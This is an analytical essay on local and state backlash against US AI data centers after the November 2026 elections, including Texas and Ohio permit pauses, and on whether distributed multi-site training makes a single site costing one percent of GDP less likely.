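### Voters, governors and a slowdown in AI

On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers in 10 states, and the industry lost 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a site of up to 1.4 gigawatts, residents also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

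In an NBC News exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that several Ohio towns passed restrictions with about 70 percent of the vote. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), an organizer in northern Florida said that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he knocked on doors.

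Statewide limits are a more serious obstacle than town bans, because a town's ban applies only inside the town and the developer of a threshold site needs just one willing host. New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers in July 2026. In October, Oregon extended an earlier freeze to cover air and water-discharge permits through July 1, 2027. The governors-elect of Texas, Georgia and Maine have called for pauses.

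Texas matters most because it has about a quarter of planned US AI construction, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Governor Greg Abbott stopped the state's environmental permits for data centers on September 21, but the state was issuing them again by November 16. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the election, takes office on January 19 and wants a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents.

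If Hinojosa stops permits on that first day, a pause until the session ends on May 31 would last a little over four months, and one until new laws take effect on September 1 would last more than seven. Such a pause could badly hurt a project due in 2027, but it would be a small part of the schedule for a site due in 2032.

Stanciuc lists Nexus Hubbard, a 6.4-gigawatt Texas site meant mostly for Anthropic, among the sites under construction. If 6.4 gigawatts is facility power, the full site would have 4.6 to 5.8 IT-GW and cost $250 billion to $320 billion at $55 billion per IT-GW, just short of today's threshold. If it is IT power, the site would cost about $350 billion, above today's threshold but below the one for 2030.

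Ohio may matter even more, because PORTS-Pike, the largest signed plan in the country, is there and still needs state approvals. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reported before the election that candidates on both sides in Ohio supported a pause. A freeze on state permits could delay PORTS-Pike even if Pike County wants it.

So far, restrictions have stopped little construction. Barkin and colleagues estimated in September that about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity was in areas with local restrictions, but that only 1.5 gigawatts faced delay. Most of the rest already had legal protection or would not need the paused approval until the pause ended. They consider the capacity due in 2027 largely safe because about three-quarters of it in the top 20 states was already under construction. Construction had not started on most of the 62 gigawatts they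 expect in 2028.

Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity. Three weeks after the election, it still thought another 52 gigawatts could open in 2028, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). These forecasts cover only the next two years, so they are weak evidence about 2031, by which time several states could have permanent rules.

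Many of the proposed rules would raise costs without stopping construction. Hinojosa wants union labor, no nondisclosure agreements, and proof that households will not pay more for power or water. A bill to repeal the Texas sales tax exemption for data centers has 23 backers in the state senate, including the Republican who chairs its finance committee. At the state's 6.25 percent rate, the tax on $240 billion of Nvidia equipment would be $15 billion. An owner who could afford the site could probably also afford the tax, or could build in a state that kept its exemption.

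Proposals to slow frontier AI would affect every state at once. Fitzgerald's trillion-dollar forecast for 2027 assumes no serious "pacing" of the AI market. The effect would depend on what a government restricted. A developer required to wait several months between models could use its chips to serve customers in the meantime, and might still want a larger site. A limit on the size of training runs would remove one reason to put so many chips together. A limit on how much computing a company could own or operate at one site could prevent a site of this size altogether, if the limit were low enough and other countries adopted it too.

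### Several sites instead of one

A company can spend far more than one percent of GDP on computing without spending that much at any one site. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) write in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX expects to build about 13 gigawatts across several sites in 2027. They counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction in early November and had identified more than 9 gigawatts in total. At $55 billion per IT-GW, 13 gigawatts would cost over $500 billion, even if that figure is facility power and overhead is at the top of its usual range.

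The rest of the industry is building smaller sites. SemiAnalysis found more than 24 gigawatts in advanced construction at 40 campuses, all due in 2027. They average about 0.6 gigawatts each, roughly a thirteenth of what a site costing one percent of GDP would need.

With $300 billion, a company could build one site of 5.5 IT-GW or five sites of 1.1 IT-GW each. Five sites could use spare power in five places, and several could open before one large site got its transmission line. If one state stopped issuing permits, work could continue in the others. Lenders might also prefer smaller buildings in several regions, which would be easier to rent out again if the first tenant failed.

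Long-distance networking reduces the need to keep the chips together. In one common training method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their updates. If the model has 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each takes two bytes, a full update is 20 terabytes. A link that carries 100 terabits a second, which needs only a handful of fiber pairs, would send it in 1.6 seconds.

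If the sites exchanged updates once a minute, the chips would lose less than 3 percent of their time, even if they all sat idle during each transfer. Distance adds little delay, since light travels 1,000 kilometers through fiber in about 5 milliseconds. Developers can also let each site train alone for many steps before combining the results, which cuts the traffic but can make training less efficient.

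Running several sites together is harder than this arithmetic suggests, because a fault at one site can hold up the others and a developer has to match the speed of sites with different chips. But the fastest connections are needed within one copy of a model, and a copy can fit in far less than 6 IT-GW. Serving users requires even less communication between sites. A developer therefore has no obvious technical need to put 6 IT-GW in one place.

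The stronger reasons for building on one site are land, power and politics. Once a developer has a pipeline, a high-voltage connection and a local government that wants the tax revenue, adding a building there may be easier than starting elsewhere. Many buildings can also share the spare generators of one large power plant. If public opposition leads most towns to refuse data centers, developers may keep expanding in the few that accept them.

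The largest site could reach the threshold even if construction doesn't become more concentrated. Goldman Sachs forecast in October that US data center capacity would be 64 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 90 at the end of 2027, according to China National Radio. Colossus 2, with 1.25 IT-GW, is about 2 percent of the 2026 figure. At the same share, a site would have 8 IT-GW when total US capacity reached about 410 gigawatts.

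Goldman's figure of 52 gigawatts added in 2028 would bring the national total to 142 gigawatts. If additions continued at that rate, the total would reach 410 gigawatts in early 2034. If additions rose to 84 gigawatts a year by 2030, as SemiAnalysis forecasts, the total would reach 410 gigawatts around the middle of 2032. But if owners spread capacity across more sites and the largest site's share fell by half, even the faster path would not produce an 8 IT-GW site until about 2037, and the threshold would be higher by then.

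### Which obstacles delay and which could prevent

| Obstacle | Likely delay | What could turn it into prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines and transformers | Up to about five years from a new order, partly during construction | Little, since other generators are available |
| Transmission lines | Five to ten years | No gas supply or air permits for on-site power |
| Chips and memory | Months, for a buyer willing to pay | A long collapse in supply |
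| State permit pauses | About four months to a year | Lasting bans in most states with enough land and gas |
| Money | Depends on investors | AI revenue that stops growing for years |
| Rules to slow AI | Months, for waiting periods | A low limit on computing at one site |
| Spreading out | None for the company's total computing | Owners who keep preferring several sites |

Delays also raise the target, because one percent of GDP grows by about $20 billion a year in the early 2030s, enough to pay for another third of a gigawatt of IT capacity. A developer adding 2 GW of IT capacity a year could build that extra capacity in about two months, so equipment shortages and temporary pauses are unlikely on their own to prevent a site from reaching the threshold.

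If no site ever costs one percent of US GDP, the most likely reasons are weak AI revenue, which would slow the whole industry, and a choice to spread computing across multiple sites, which could keep each one below that threshold even during a boom.
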